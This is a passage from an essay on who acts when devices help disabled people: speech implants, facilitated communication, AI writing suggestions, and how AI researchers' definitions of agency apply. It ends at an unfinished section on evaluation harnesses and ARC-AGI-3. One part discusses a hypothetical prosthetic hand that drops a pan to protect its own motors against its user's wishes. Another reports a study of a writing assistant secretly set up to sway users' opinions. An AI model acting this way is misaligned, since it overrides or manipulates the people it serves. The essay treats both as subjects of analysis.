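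A different design avoids this trade-off but has another. In 2025 Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues reported a system, used by the same man, that turned his brain signals directly into sound with almost no delay and without a language model. He could stress a word, turn a sentence into a question and sing short melodies. The sounds came more directly from him, but listeners understood only a little over half of the words.

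### Saying and merely thinking

A device that reads speech from the brain could also output something its user never meant to say. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, with four people who had electrodes in the motor cortex, including the man with the speech implant. Saying a word silently in one's head produced much the same pattern of activity as trying to say it, but weaker.

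In three participants, a decoder trained only on attempted speech could pick up imagined sentences better than chance. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, without being told to count in words, the decoder picked up numbers that tended to rise as they counted. It did badly with freer thought. When Kunz and colleagues asked people to think of a favourite film quotation, for example, the output was mostly gibberish. Even when participants deliberately imagined sentences for the decoder to read, it got 26 to 54 per cent of the words wrong with the large vocabulary.

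Trying to speak did differ from inner speech in another way, by shifting the overall level of brain activity in a consistent direction whatever the word. Kunz and colleagues call this the "motor-intent" dimension. It was present even in a man who could move only his eyes, so that trying to speak and imagining speech looked the same from the outside. This fits Hugh McCann's view that a paralysed person's trying is much the same as anyone else's. The data from this man cover one patient and seven words, but they are evidence of a physical difference between trying to say something and just thinking it.

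Kunz and colleagues used the difference between attempted and inner speech to keep thoughts private. They trained a decoder on both kinds and labelled all the inner speech as silence. It then ignored imagined sentences and decoded attempted ones as well as before, though they tested this only on recordings. For people who prefer inner speech because trying to talk is tiring, they added a password, so that the device did nothing until the user imagined a particular phrase. In tests with one woman, the device was right 98.75 per cent of the time about whether she had imagined the phrase.

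Suppose a future device fails to distinguish what its user thinks from what she decides to say, and prints "what a bore" while she is listening to her brother-in-law. The words came from her, but she didn't say them, because saying something is an act and she had only had a thought. So a message can express exactly what is in someone's mind without being her message. A device meant to speak for her has to respond to her decision to speak as well as to her words.

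### A copilot that doesn't know the destination

A similar problem arises when software helps to steer movement. In 2025 Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, combined a cap of scalp electrodes with an AI "copilot". Scalp signals are noisy, so the copilot used information about the task to infer the user's probable target and helped move the cursor or robotic arm there. With the copilot, a paralysed participant hit targets 3.9 times as well and could use the arm to move blocks to chosen places, which he couldn't do without it.

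The copilot knew how to get to a block but not which block the user was supposed to move. If there are eight blocks, a copilot that ignores the user will pick the right one an eighth of the time, so a much higher score shows that the user is choosing. A video of the arm fetching the only cup on a kitchen table would look just as impressive, but it would be much less clear that the user was choosing, because the arm would probably fetch the cup whatever he was thinking.

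### Where the user ends

The simplest account treats all these devices as instruments, like pens. The standard conception of action fits this account well. Hawking chose words by twitching his cheek, and by choosing them he told an audience about black holes. The act is still his despite the machinery in between, just as turning on a light is still the act of the person who flips the switch.

Davidson's claim that we never do more than move our bodies is harder to apply to a person who steers a cursor through an implant and may not move at all. In their 2019 paper *Doing Things with Thoughts*, Steffen Steinert and colleagues point out that a person might act without moving, and that philosophical and legal ideas of action have usually assumed some bodily movement. The American Model Penal Code, for example, defines an act as a bodily movement. Under that definition, typing a threat would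 be an act but sending the same threat through an implant would not, which seems like a fault in the definition. A causal theory of action needs less revision, since it can require that an intention cause the right event in the right way without requiring that event to be a muscle movement.

But it isn't obvious what the user of an implant does first. The man with the speech implant also used it to control a cursor. At first, researchers told him to try to move his right hand as if it held a mouse, so he moved the cursor *by* trying to move his hand. He later told them that he had stopped thinking about movement and now relied on "intuition". If that is accurate, he had come to move the cursor directly, as other people move their fingers, and it had become less like a tool and more like a limb for him.

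In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that equipment can be part of a person's mind. In their example, Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook and sets off too. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the notebook plays the same part in his life as memory does in hers. The argument applies to the notebook only because Otto always has it with him, can easily consult it, trusts it automatically and at some point endorsed what it contains.

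Hawking's saved lectures meet those conditions fairly well, but the suggestions from the word predictor on the same computer don't. According to Nautilus' *Stephen Hawking’s Eternal Voice*, he tried a lecture out and polished it beforehand, then sent it to the synthesiser one sentence at a time. He had never endorsed the predictor's suggestions and didn't trust them automatically. He looked at each one and decided whether to use it. So even someone who accepts that Otto's notebook is part of his mind has no reason to say the same of these suggestions.

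By contrast, Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues (2017), in *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents*, treat the device as a separate agent. They define agency as the degree to which a system can have, seek and achieve goals. An ordinary artificial hand turns muscle signals into movement in a fixed way. A more advanced one might adapt to its user, have its own goals, and eventually build a model of what the user is trying to do. They call the user the "director" and the hand the "assistant", and expect the pair to achieve more as the hand gains agency, though they present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

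One of their examples shows a possible drawback for the user. The hand might start with the goal of protecting its motors from overheating, and only gradually learn to put the user's wishes first. Suppose it lets go of a heavy pan to protect its motors. The hand, or the engineers who gave it that goal, let go of the pan. The user neither dropped it on purpose nor lost her grip. Pilarski and colleagues make a helpful comparison with guide dogs. A good guide dog will refuse to lead its owner into traffic, and people call that the dog's refusal, not the owner's.

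In all of these accounts the user already knows what she wants. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) think language models have changed this. They deny, for much the same reasons as Jaeger, that the models are autonomous agents, but they argue that a person and a model together can produce what they call "midtended" agency. In later work with Marta Pérez-Verdugo, Barandiaran explained that the word stands between *intended*, where the person directs the process from within, and *extended*, where a tool carries the process further. In midtended agency, the model's suggestions arrive while the person is still forming the intention.

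For example, a man begins a letter of condolence with "I'll always remember your father's", and his predictive text software suggests "laugh". He hadn't been thinking of the laugh, but the word reminds him of it, and it is better than what he was going to write. It would be odd to say that the software merely carried out his intention, because he didn't intend to mention the laugh until he read the word. But it would also be odd to say that the software remembered the laugh, since only he could recognise the suggestion as true.

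### Independence as control

Disabled people had practical reasons to work out whose act it is when a helper makes the movements. The independent living movement began in Berkeley, California, where Ed Roberts, who was paralysed by polio, and other disabled students organised their own attendants. In 1972 they helped found the first Center for Independent Living. Rehabilitation staff at the time tended to measure independence by how many tasks a patient could do unaided, but the movement measured it by how much control people had over their own lives. Adolf Ratzka, who brought these ideas to Sweden, wrote that independent living doesn't mean wanting to do everything by oneself.

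A common example compares two men who take a long time to dress themselves. One pays an attendant, who dresses him in 15 minutes, and then goes to work. The other dresses himself in two hours and is then too tired to go out. The second man is more independent by the rehabilitation measure, but the first is more independent by the movement's measure because he chose the shirt, the time and the attendant, and can dismiss the attendant.

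On this view, Hawking's dependence on his nurses and assistants took nothing away from his agency as long as they did what he decided. By the same standard, the problem in the case of the brother-in-law was that the device took away the woman's control over whether to say her words, even though it got them right. In the case of the artificial hand, what matters is whether she could have told it to put the pan first and risk the motors.

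Control is harder to judge when people need help deciding. *Transforming Perceptions* (Hadar Souval, Haber and colleagues, 2025) proposes generative AI as a "cognitive copilot" that could help people with cognitive disabilities in areas including reasoning, planning and making decisions. An attendant who fetches the shirt someone asked for doesn't affect the decision. One who explains that it will rain, and that the blue coat is the waterproof one, may improve it. But a copilot that always lists the option it recommends first could end up making the decision for a user who still feels in charge.

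### Facilitated communication

A helper can even supply the whole message without noticing. In facilitated communication, a helper called a facilitator supports the hand or arm of someone who can't speak, often an autistic person or someone with an intellectual disability, while that person types. Rosemary Crossley developed it in Australia in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen of Syracuse University introduced it to the United States around 1990. People thought incapable of language seemed to type fluent sentences and even poems. The facilitators believed they were only steadying a hand.

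Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested this in 1993 at a residential centre in New York State whose staff used the method and hoped to show that it worked. They chose the 12 residents who seemed best at it, along with nine facilitators. Each resident looked at a picture of an ordinary object and typed what it was. The facilitator couldn't see the resident's picture. In some trials the facilitator saw no picture, and in others saw one that might or might not match the resident's.

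None of the 12 residents typed the right answer unless the facilitator had seen the same picture. When the two had seen different pictures, the typed word sometimes named the facilitator's picture.

Defenders of the method objected that tests make people anxious and that someone may know what a picture shows but be unable to find the word. Those are reasonable explanations for silence or mistakes, and a brain scan that fails to detect a patient's awareness should be interpreted with the same caution. But neither can explain how a resident looking at one object could type the name of another that only the facilitator could see, which shows that the answer came from the facilitator.

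In 1992 Janyce Boynton, a facilitator in Maine, seemed to be helping a teenage girl type accusations of sexual abuse against her family, and the authorities took the girl from her home. To test who was writing the messages, Howard Shane, a specialist in communication aids, showed the girl and Boynton different pictures. The typed answers matched what Boynton had seen. She accepted the result, gave up facilitated communication and later became one of its critics.

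Facilitators could supply the answers themselves without being dishonest. In 2003 Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students to rest their fingers on another person's and press a key for yes or no whenever they felt that person begin to press. The other person was working for the experimenters and couldn't hear the questions, so the students were answering them without knowing it. They got 87 per cent of the easy questions right, but still gave the other person much of the credit.

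The American Psychological Association resolved in 1994 that no scientific evidence supported facilitated communication. In 2018 the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association called it a discredited technique that nobody should use, citing extensive evidence that the facilitators write the messages. That same year, Bronwyn Hemsley and colleagues searched for newer studies and found none showing that the disabled person was the author.

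Some related methods, in which the helper holds up a letter board and doesn't touch the user, still have defenders. In 2020, Vikram Jaswal and colleagues tracked the eyes of nine autistic people using such boards and found that they usually looked at each letter about half a second before pointing to it. The researchers took this as a sign that the users were spelling for themselves. The result does show that the users weren't pointing at random, but it doesn't rule out cues from the helper, who held the board and could have known the answers. A test that shows the user and helper different pictures would be cheaper than eye tracking and give better evidence of who is choosing the words.

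### Changing what only the user knows

Wheeler's experiment gives a test of authorship for any helper or device. A tester gives the user information that the helper doesn't have, then changes that information and checks whether the output changes. The tester then keeps the user's information the same, changes the helper's, and checks whether the output still changes.

The speech implant passes the test, because when researchers gave the man a different sentence to copy, the output matched the new sentence almost word for word. The output also depends very slightly on the device, since a different language model would have changed a few words where the signals were unclear, as with "bills" and "pills".

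A pass can count only for the kind of message tested, because someone who can name a picture without help might still rely on a helper to compose most of a long letter. The test also does not show whether the user meant to speak. A device that printed the woman's opinion of her brother-in-law would pass even if she had not meant to share it, because only she knew that opinion. To call a message hers, one also has to check that it stays unsent when she decides to keep it to herself.

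Replies drafted by a language model are a harder case, and people who type slowly have the most to gain from them. Intel's *Assistive Context-Aware Toolkit (ACAT)*, the software first built for Hawking, now predicts whole sentences as well as words. Suppose a man types one word a minute, and his sister messages to ask whether he is coming on Sunday. The software offers "Yes, I've been looking forward to it all week!", "Sorry, I can't make it this time" and "What time should I be there?", and he picks the first.

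Only part of the reply depends on things he alone knows. If his doctor had told him that morning to stay in bed, he would have picked the second reply, so the acceptance is his. If he had been dreading the visit and going out of duty, he would probably still have picked the first, because it was the only one that said yes. "Looking forward to it all week" therefore doesn't depend on how he has felt all week. The software wrote that part, and his sister has no way of knowing that it did.

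Choosing among three replies conveys at most

$$\log_2 3 \approx 1.6 \text{ bits}$$

whereas the 45 or so characters of the reply he picked would carry perhaps 45 bits if he had composed it himself, by Shannon's estimate. Nearly all the wording therefore came from somewhere else. That doesn't make his contribution unimportant, because information isn't the same as importance. A patient who answers yes or no to an operation supplies one bit, and it is the one that matters.

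Sending the reply was his act, though composing it mostly wasn't, and he is also responsible for all of it in a way that the software isn't. A minister who reads out an adviser's speech has made the promises in it, whoever thought of them. Likewise, if the man sends the reply and stays at home, he has broken his word to his sister.

It also matters whether a person knows what she wants to say before the model suggests anything. In 2024 Shanqing Cai and colleagues described SpeakFaster, a system in which people with ALS typed the first letters of the words they had in mind and a language model expanded them into a sentence. Because they already knew what they wanted to say, they could tell when the sentence was wrong. The man with the three replies may not have known what he wanted to say, in which case he had nothing to compare the replies with.

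The second half of the test gives some evidence that this affects people. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had secretly set up to favour one side. The side it favoured affected both what people wrote and what they said they believed in a survey afterwards. Their texts depended on something only the assistant had, as the typing did in Wheeler's study. Unlike Wheeler's residents, the writers could have deleted every suggestion, and many ended up agreeing with what they had written. This is close to what Barandiaran and Almendros mean by midtended agency, and it makes a user's later agreement rather weak evidence that the idea was hers.

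How much a choice tells us about what someone wants also depends on how much time and effort the alternatives take. Someone who types 60 words a minute can reject all three replies and write her own in ten seconds, so if she accepts one, she is probably happy with it. The man would need about ten minutes to tell his sister that he'll come but can't stay long because the last visit exhausted him. He might well choose the cheerful reply just to get it done. To find out how far such replies are his own, a researcher could ask him later, when he has time, what he would have written, and compare the two.

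## Do AI researchers' definitions of agency fit people who act through devices?

Asking whose act a message is assumes that the person behind it is an agent. AI researchers have several definitions of an agent, most written with software, robots or thermostats in mind. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung says what his account implies about paralysed people. The other researchers don't say what theirs imply about patients, so this has to be inferred from the wording of their definitions, and they might reject the inference.

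Four cases are enough to separate the definitions. A woman who can't move any muscle, including her eyes, talks through a speech implant. At night someone switches the implant off, and she lies awake. A man who can speak but can't move his arms or legs has carers who dress him, cook for him and turn his pages. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room drops below 20°C. (The woman is imaginary. The man with the best-documented speech implant can still move his eyes, so he has other ways to act when it is off.)

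### An agenda and a way to act on it

In the 1990s, people disagreed about how the new "software agents" differed from ordinary programs. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) proposed a formal definition to settle the question. As in Franklin's later paper with Kugele, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". Its actions must also affect what it senses later, which rules out a lot of software. A payroll program takes in hours and puts out payslips, but the payslips don't normally change what it takes in next month. It also doesn't act over time, because it runs once and then stops until somebody starts it again.

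With the implant on, the woman easily meets the definition, because she asks why her daughter is late and hears an answer she wouldn't have heard otherwise. The man with carers meets it too. He asks for the window to be opened and soon feels the draught, and the definition doesn't require him to open it himself.

At night the woman still senses her surroundings and has an agenda, but she doesn't act on anything outside her head. Whether she is an agent then depends on how long a period "over time" covers. If it covers her whole week, the night is only a gap, as sleep is for everybody else. But if the implant breaks and nobody can repair it, the gap never ends, and she no longer meets the definition. She is then like the payroll program, which does nothing until somebody starts it, except that she can still think.

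A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent, though they put it at the low end of their range because it has only one or two senses, a single action and a very simple control structure. It runs the heating, which changes the temperature it will sense later. The definition also requires an agent to pursue its own agenda, but the thermostat's agenda came from the householder, so "own" can't mean much here. It is hard to accept a definition that includes the thermostat but not a woman working out a proof. But Franklin and Graesser wanted to sort software, and no program they had in mind was in her position.

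### Agents as things one can predict

An observer who takes what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett calls something an intentional system if this strategy predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously", and he thinks being predictable in this way is all there is to really having beliefs.

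This fits the man with carers very well. We can predict whether his window will be open at noon much better from what he wants and what weather he expects than from which carer is on duty. If all his carers were replaced, the room would go on much as before, but a different patient would soon have it arranged differently.

We can use the stance to make predictions about the woman even at night, when she isn't doing anything. Suppose that at three in the morning two nurses outside her door discuss moving her to another ward. Anyone who assumes that she heard, understood and objected can predict what she will say when the implant comes back on at eight. Someone who thinks she stopped being an agent at bedtime can't explain her complaint. If the implant never comes back on, we can still use the stance to make predictions, provided that brain activity counts as behaviour. Adrian Owen's team in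 effect took the stance towards the young woman in the scanner. They supposed that she might understand the request and comply with it, so they knew which parts of her brain to watch.

The stance also works on a thermostat. According to *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, one would have to say that the thermostat closed its switch because it perceived that the room was too cold and wanted it warmer. The commentary also suggests when such an explanation is worth giving. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Describing them all as looking for food shows something they have in common, which physiology would miss. A simple thermostat's behaviour already has a single mechanical explanation, such as a strip of metal that bends as it cools, and attributing beliefs to the thermostat adds nothing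 to that explanation. The man in bed is more like the animal, since he can get his window opened by asking, by complaining of the heat, or by telling the new carer to ask the old one.

### Would it act differently if the world did?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not fit, even though it stops the water as well as anything designed to do so, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

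Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square nine times in ten and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose only three times in four and slides the other way otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, those two numbers swap. They also swap if the ice gets so bad that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four. In either case, a mouse that has had time to notice will start choosing left.

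In words, the diagram for this example is:

- the mouse's choice → the square it reaches → whether it gets the cheese
- how the ice works → the mouse's rule for choosing
- where the cheese usually is → the mouse's rule for choosing

The top line describes what happens on any one run. The arrows below it lead from facts about the world back to the mouse's rule. These arrows make the mouse an agent, and the rock has none.

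Kenton and colleagues find out what the mouse wants by removing causal links. If the square it reaches no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so it must have wanted to reach the square only to get the cheese. If its choice no longer affects where it goes, it stops responding to changes in the cheese as well.

Kenton and colleagues don't discuss implants, but the decoder in an implant is much like the ice, because it comes between what a person attempts and what happens. In 2019 Sofia Sakellaridi, Richard Andersen and colleagues reported on a tetraplegic participant who controlled a cursor through electrodes in the anterior intraparietal area of the brain. To see how the participant would respond, they changed how the decoder turned neural activity into movement, so that the cursor went off course. The participant learned to correct for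 this by aiming away from the target. This adjustment matches the arrow from the ice to the mouse's rule.

With some other alterations, no change of aim would have worked, and the recorded brain activity didn't adapt, though Sakellaridi and colleagues thought more training might have helped. The test shouldn't require success, because the participant would then have been an agent with some decoders and not with others, even though a person can notice that something is wrong and want to fix it without being able to. The proofs in *Discovering Agents* also assume that agents always choose the best available policy, which people often don't.

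*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on this definition and describes a similar case in a machine, an advanced robotic gripper that can adjust its policy when one of its parts becomes less responsive to its commands. Under the paper's definition, an agent must be able to choose actions that serve an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. Someone else can set the goal, as long as the agent works out how to achieve it.

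A thermostat fails both versions of the test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues accept that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. They take the same view of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to a change in the world, but the finished policy usually doesn't, because it is frozen.

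The woman can pass this test even at night, when nothing she attempts has any effect, because switching the implant on or off changes how her actions influence the world. She tries to speak when she knows that it is on, presumably doesn't bother when she knows that it is off, and starts again in the morning. A mouse would do much the same if an experimenter disconnected its choices from its movements and later reconnected them. Giving up at night is therefore evidence for her agency. The same reasoning applies to the extinction hypothesis. Someone who stops trying to communicate after months without an answer has adapted her policy, and she is still an agent if she would try again once she had a channel.

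This works only if the woman knows about the change. Kenton and colleagues point out that telling people is easy, but a paralysed patient who was also deaf might not realise that anyone had switched on her implant. A patient might also use a working channel if she had one, but if nobody can give her one, nobody can find out.

A person can also adapt to a device that changes what she says. Kenton and colleagues consider an AI agent whose decisions a human can override, and conclude that the agent should generally take this into account. The language model in a speech implant overrides its user when it prints "pills" for "bills". If she learns that it always makes this change, she can use the word "invoices" instead.

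The man with carers passes the test as well. If he wants a jumper and a new carer thinks "top" means a T-shirt, he will change his instructions. Counting the agents in his room is harder. The method in *Discovering Agents* assigns decisions to the same agent if they serve the same goal, and it considers only goals pursued for their own sake. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that when a robot shares the goal of the person it is helping, their method wrongly finds one agent instead of two. It would also wrongly count the man and a devoted carer as one agent if she wanted only what he wanted. A carer who worked purely for her wages would count as a separate agent, because the man's comfort would matter to her only as a way of getting paid.

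### Agency in degrees

Dung doesn't think a yes or no answer to whether a system is an agent is very informative, so he scores systems on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy (starting and running without someone else's deliberate intervention), efficacy, planning, and intentionality, by which he means acting for reasons. A system has efficacy if its goal-directed behaviour affects the world "without someone else's mediation or intervention".

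Dung says this doesn't diminish the agency of paraplegic people, because they have many ways to affect their surroundings directly. He says people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, are agents with high scores on the other four dimensions but no efficacy. The woman whose implant is off is in the same position, so she is also an agent by his definition.

Dung's account has a problem when the implant is on. Dung also denies efficacy to a language model that only produces text, because a person has to act on what it writes. By this reasoning, the woman's speech gives her no efficacy, and switching off her implant takes none away. She would have a little if she could also steer a cursor, since Dung allows low efficacy to systems that act in a virtual environment. The man with carers also has little or none, yet he can get his walls painted blue by asking, while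 someone who can't ask has no way to get it done. A measure of how much a person affects the world ought to reflect that difference.

A thermostat affects the temperature of a room without anyone's help, so it scores higher on efficacy than either of them. It also seems to meet Dung's minimal standard for having a goal, because it keeps returning the room to the same temperature. For one system to have more agency than another overall, Dung requires it to score at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. The woman scores far higher than the thermostat on planning and acting for reasons but lower on efficacy, so by this rule she doesn't have more agency overall. Dung doesn't mention this result, and he could avoid it by also counting what people bring about through others.

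Chai and Railton use a similar profile, with seven capacities:

- *Representation*: detecting and representing the surroundings, one's own state and the behaviours available
- *Goal-directedness*: having or acquiring goals or values, and using one's resources to pursue them
- *Expectation*: estimating the value of each available behaviour
- *Decision-making*: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those estimates or other criteria
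- *Planning and self-monitoring*: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time
- *Learning*: noticing when things don't turn out as expected, and revising one's expectations
- *Autonomy*: exercising the other six "more or less independently, that is, without external control or intervention"

They use "agency" for a process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process. This distinction fits the woman at night well. She is still an agent because her architecture hasn't changed, even though she isn't exercising any agency outside her head.

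Chai and Railton put a motion-activated light switch at the bottom of the scale. It only starts one of a fixed set of responses, and they don't credit it with much agency. An ordinary thermostat belongs beside it. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks the floor for dust ranks higher. They also count smart glasses as an agent, though the glasses can affect a kitchen only by telling the wearer what to do. They should therefore also count a man who affects his room only by telling his carers what to do. Under Dung's definition, both the glasses and the man would lack efficacy.

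| | Implant on | Implant off | Carers do the physical work | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin and Graesser | Agent | Not if it stays off | Agent | Agent, at the low end |
| Dennett | Agent | Agent, if later speech or brain activity counts | Agent | Agent, but trivially |
| Kenton and colleagues | Agent | Agent | Agent | Only together with its designers |
| Miehling and colleagues | Agent | Agent, if "capable" allows for a channel | Agent | Not an agent |
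| Dung | Agent with little or no efficacy | Agent with no efficacy | Agent with little or no efficacy | Minimal agent with high efficacy |
| Chai and Railton | Agent | Agent | Agent, but autonomy is unclear | Hardly an agent |

The definitions differ in the implant-off column. Franklin and Graesser require actual effects on the environment, which the woman no longer has. Dung requires them for only one of his five dimensions, so she scores lower but remains an agent. Definitions that depend on what a system *would* do, or is capable of doing, can include her. But "capable", like the standard theory of action, doesn't specify whether to imagine her with a working channel. Kenton and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by specifying that the thing to change is how her actions influence the world.

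### Being helped and being controlled

Chai and Railton's seventh capacity, autonomy, is the hardest to apply to disabled people. The man's carers intervene in his life all day. If autonomy means managing without any external intervention, he has little of it, and he would have even less if his carers gave him more help.

But Chai and Railton define autonomy as the ability to exercise *the other six capacities* independently, and most of those have little to do with muscles. A carer who lifts a cup to the man's mouth doesn't choose his goals or decide that he is thirsty. She does help carry out his plan, and carrying out plans is part of one of the six capacities, so on a strict reading he loses a little autonomy. He would lose much more if she decided that he had drunk enough.

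Chai and Railton's reasons for caring about autonomy also have more to do with control than with whether an agent has help. A driverless car needs autonomy because it may have to brake before it can consult anyone. They also compare AI agents to children, who begin at three or four to resist adult requests that seem harmful or unfair, and they argue that safety requires some independence of judgement. A man who refuses a treatment while a nurse holds his glass has that kind of independence. They say that people get most of their knowledge, skills and goals from others, so they can't think that all outside influence makes someone less of an agent.

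The definition would therefore be better without the word "intervention", especially for scoring real people or machines. One way to distinguish help from control is to ask what would happen if the other person left. Without his carers, the man would want the same things but get fewer of them. A woman whose sister makes all her decisions might act quite differently if her sister left. The independent living movement distinguished help from control in much the same way. The test is imperfect because good advice also changes what people do, and someone controlled for years may keep obeying out of habit after the other person leaves.

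The distinction between helping an agent and controlling it also applies to AI systems. A company that keeps a coding agent's servers running is helping it, while a user who gives it a task is controlling it, at least to that extent. Chai and Railton note that people still specify most of current AI agents' goals. This limits the agents' autonomy in a way that their dependence on electricity does not.

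In any case, a low score for autonomy wouldn't stop the man from being an agent. In a footnote, Chai and Railton say that the six capacities other than autonomy help to identify which systems have some degree of agency.

### Where the agent ends

All these verdicts depend partly on where we draw the boundary between an agent and its environment. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can measure agency without making such choices. They divide the minimal account of agency into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They say that judging whether a system meets any of these conditions requires first choosing a standard, and they call the four choices together a "reference frame".

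Where an agent's boundary lies can depend on the activity. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick can sensibly be treated as part of the person using it or as part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the model includes. Whether it has a goal depends on what counts as a meaningful one, since you could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C has the goal of setting the room to 20°C, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Whether a system adapts depends on what kind of change counts. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

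How we interpret the experiment with the altered decoder depends on where we draw the participant's boundary. If the participant ended at the brain, the decoder was part of the world, and learning to aim differently was the kind of adaptation to a changed world that Kenton's test is meant to detect. If the participant included the implant, the researchers had altered the participant, and the relearning was more like recovering from a stroke. The verdict on the woman at night also depends on where we draw the boundary, as Hawking's score did.

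Kenton and colleagues had already recognised that their results depend on which variables a model includes. If a model leaves out a real decision but includes its direct effects, their method will label those effects as decisions. For example, if a hospital models the man's day by recording what his carers do but not what he asks for, the method will attribute his decisions to the carers. Kenton and colleagues sensibly advise researchers to use only variables that they know how to measure and change. But nobody can measure the woman's attempts to speak without an implant, so a researcher who followed this advice would have to leave them out, and might then conclude that she makes no decisions.

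This makes frame-dependence look dangerous. If agency depends on a frame that anyone can choose, a hospital that finds the woman inconvenient can choose one in which she isn't an agent. Abel and colleagues invite this objection by repeatedly calling the choice "arbitrary".

One reply is that a fact can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 km an hour relative to the carriage and 155 km an hour relative to the ground. Both speeds are correct, and nobody can choose a different one for either frame. Similarly, once a researcher has fixed the boundary, the variables and the standards, experiments can test whether the system adapts. But physicists can also convert a speed exactly from one frame to another, which researchers cannot yet do for agency. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet defined a reference frame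 mathematically or formally proved their claim.

The reply still leaves open which frame to use. Abel and colleagues don't settle this, but suggest that Dennett's view could become a principle for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. *The intentional stance*, a set of university course notes, describes a reason to think that such a choice would reflect something real. Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, without ever thinking of them as having beliefs, would still miss real patterns in human behaviour that are visible only by taking the intentional stance.

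By this standard, a frame that draws the agent's boundary at the woman's brain is better than one that includes the implant, because it explains how she could overhear the nurses at three in the morning and complain about them at eight. In the other frame, the agent stops existing at bedtime and exists again in the morning, with new memories that the frame doesn't explain.

Prediction can't be the only standard, though. If nobody ever reconnects the woman, you can predict everything that happens in her room equally well whether or not you think of her as an agent. The reason to still count her as one is that she would speak if she had a way to, whether or not anyone ever observes it. AI safety researchers also need to know what a system would do in situations it has never been in, and successfully predicting its behavior in familiar situations may not be enough to establish that.

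## Does an evaluation test the model, or the model with its tools?

Researchers usually find out what an AI system would do by testing it, but a language model can't be tested by itself. Its core is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and returns a number for every token in its vocabulary. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, point out that other software has to turn a question into tokens and use the numbers to pick the next token. In a test of agency, more software has to carry out the model's choices and feed the results back to it. This surrounding software is called the harness, and the same model can pass a test with one harness and fail it with another.

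### What happens between two moves

A good example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released in March 2026. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

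When a language model played in the official harness in July 2026, a turn went like this:

1. The harness sent the model a short prompt, which told it to win the game, together with the current grid as text and a record of earlier turns.
2. The model reasoned privately, then wrote a reply that ended with a move.
3. The harness passed the move to the game, which returned a new grid.
4. The harness added the reply and the new grid to the record, but threw away the private reasoning.
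5. If the record had grown longer than 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part.

A grid has 4,096 cells, so 175,000 characters hold at most 42 grids. One level of one public game takes a good player about 50 moves. A model could therefore lose its record of how a level began before finishing the level.

The score depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time:

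$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human moves}}{\text{model's moves}}\right)^2$$

If people need 10 moves and the model needs 20, the model scores 25 per cent for that level. It can earn a small bonus for using fewer moves than people, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered including it if at least two of them finished every level. The average score can therefore be lower than 100 per cent, and OpenAI later estimated from the official logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. The best AI system at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on a harder set that the foundation doesn't publish.

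### Two scores for one model

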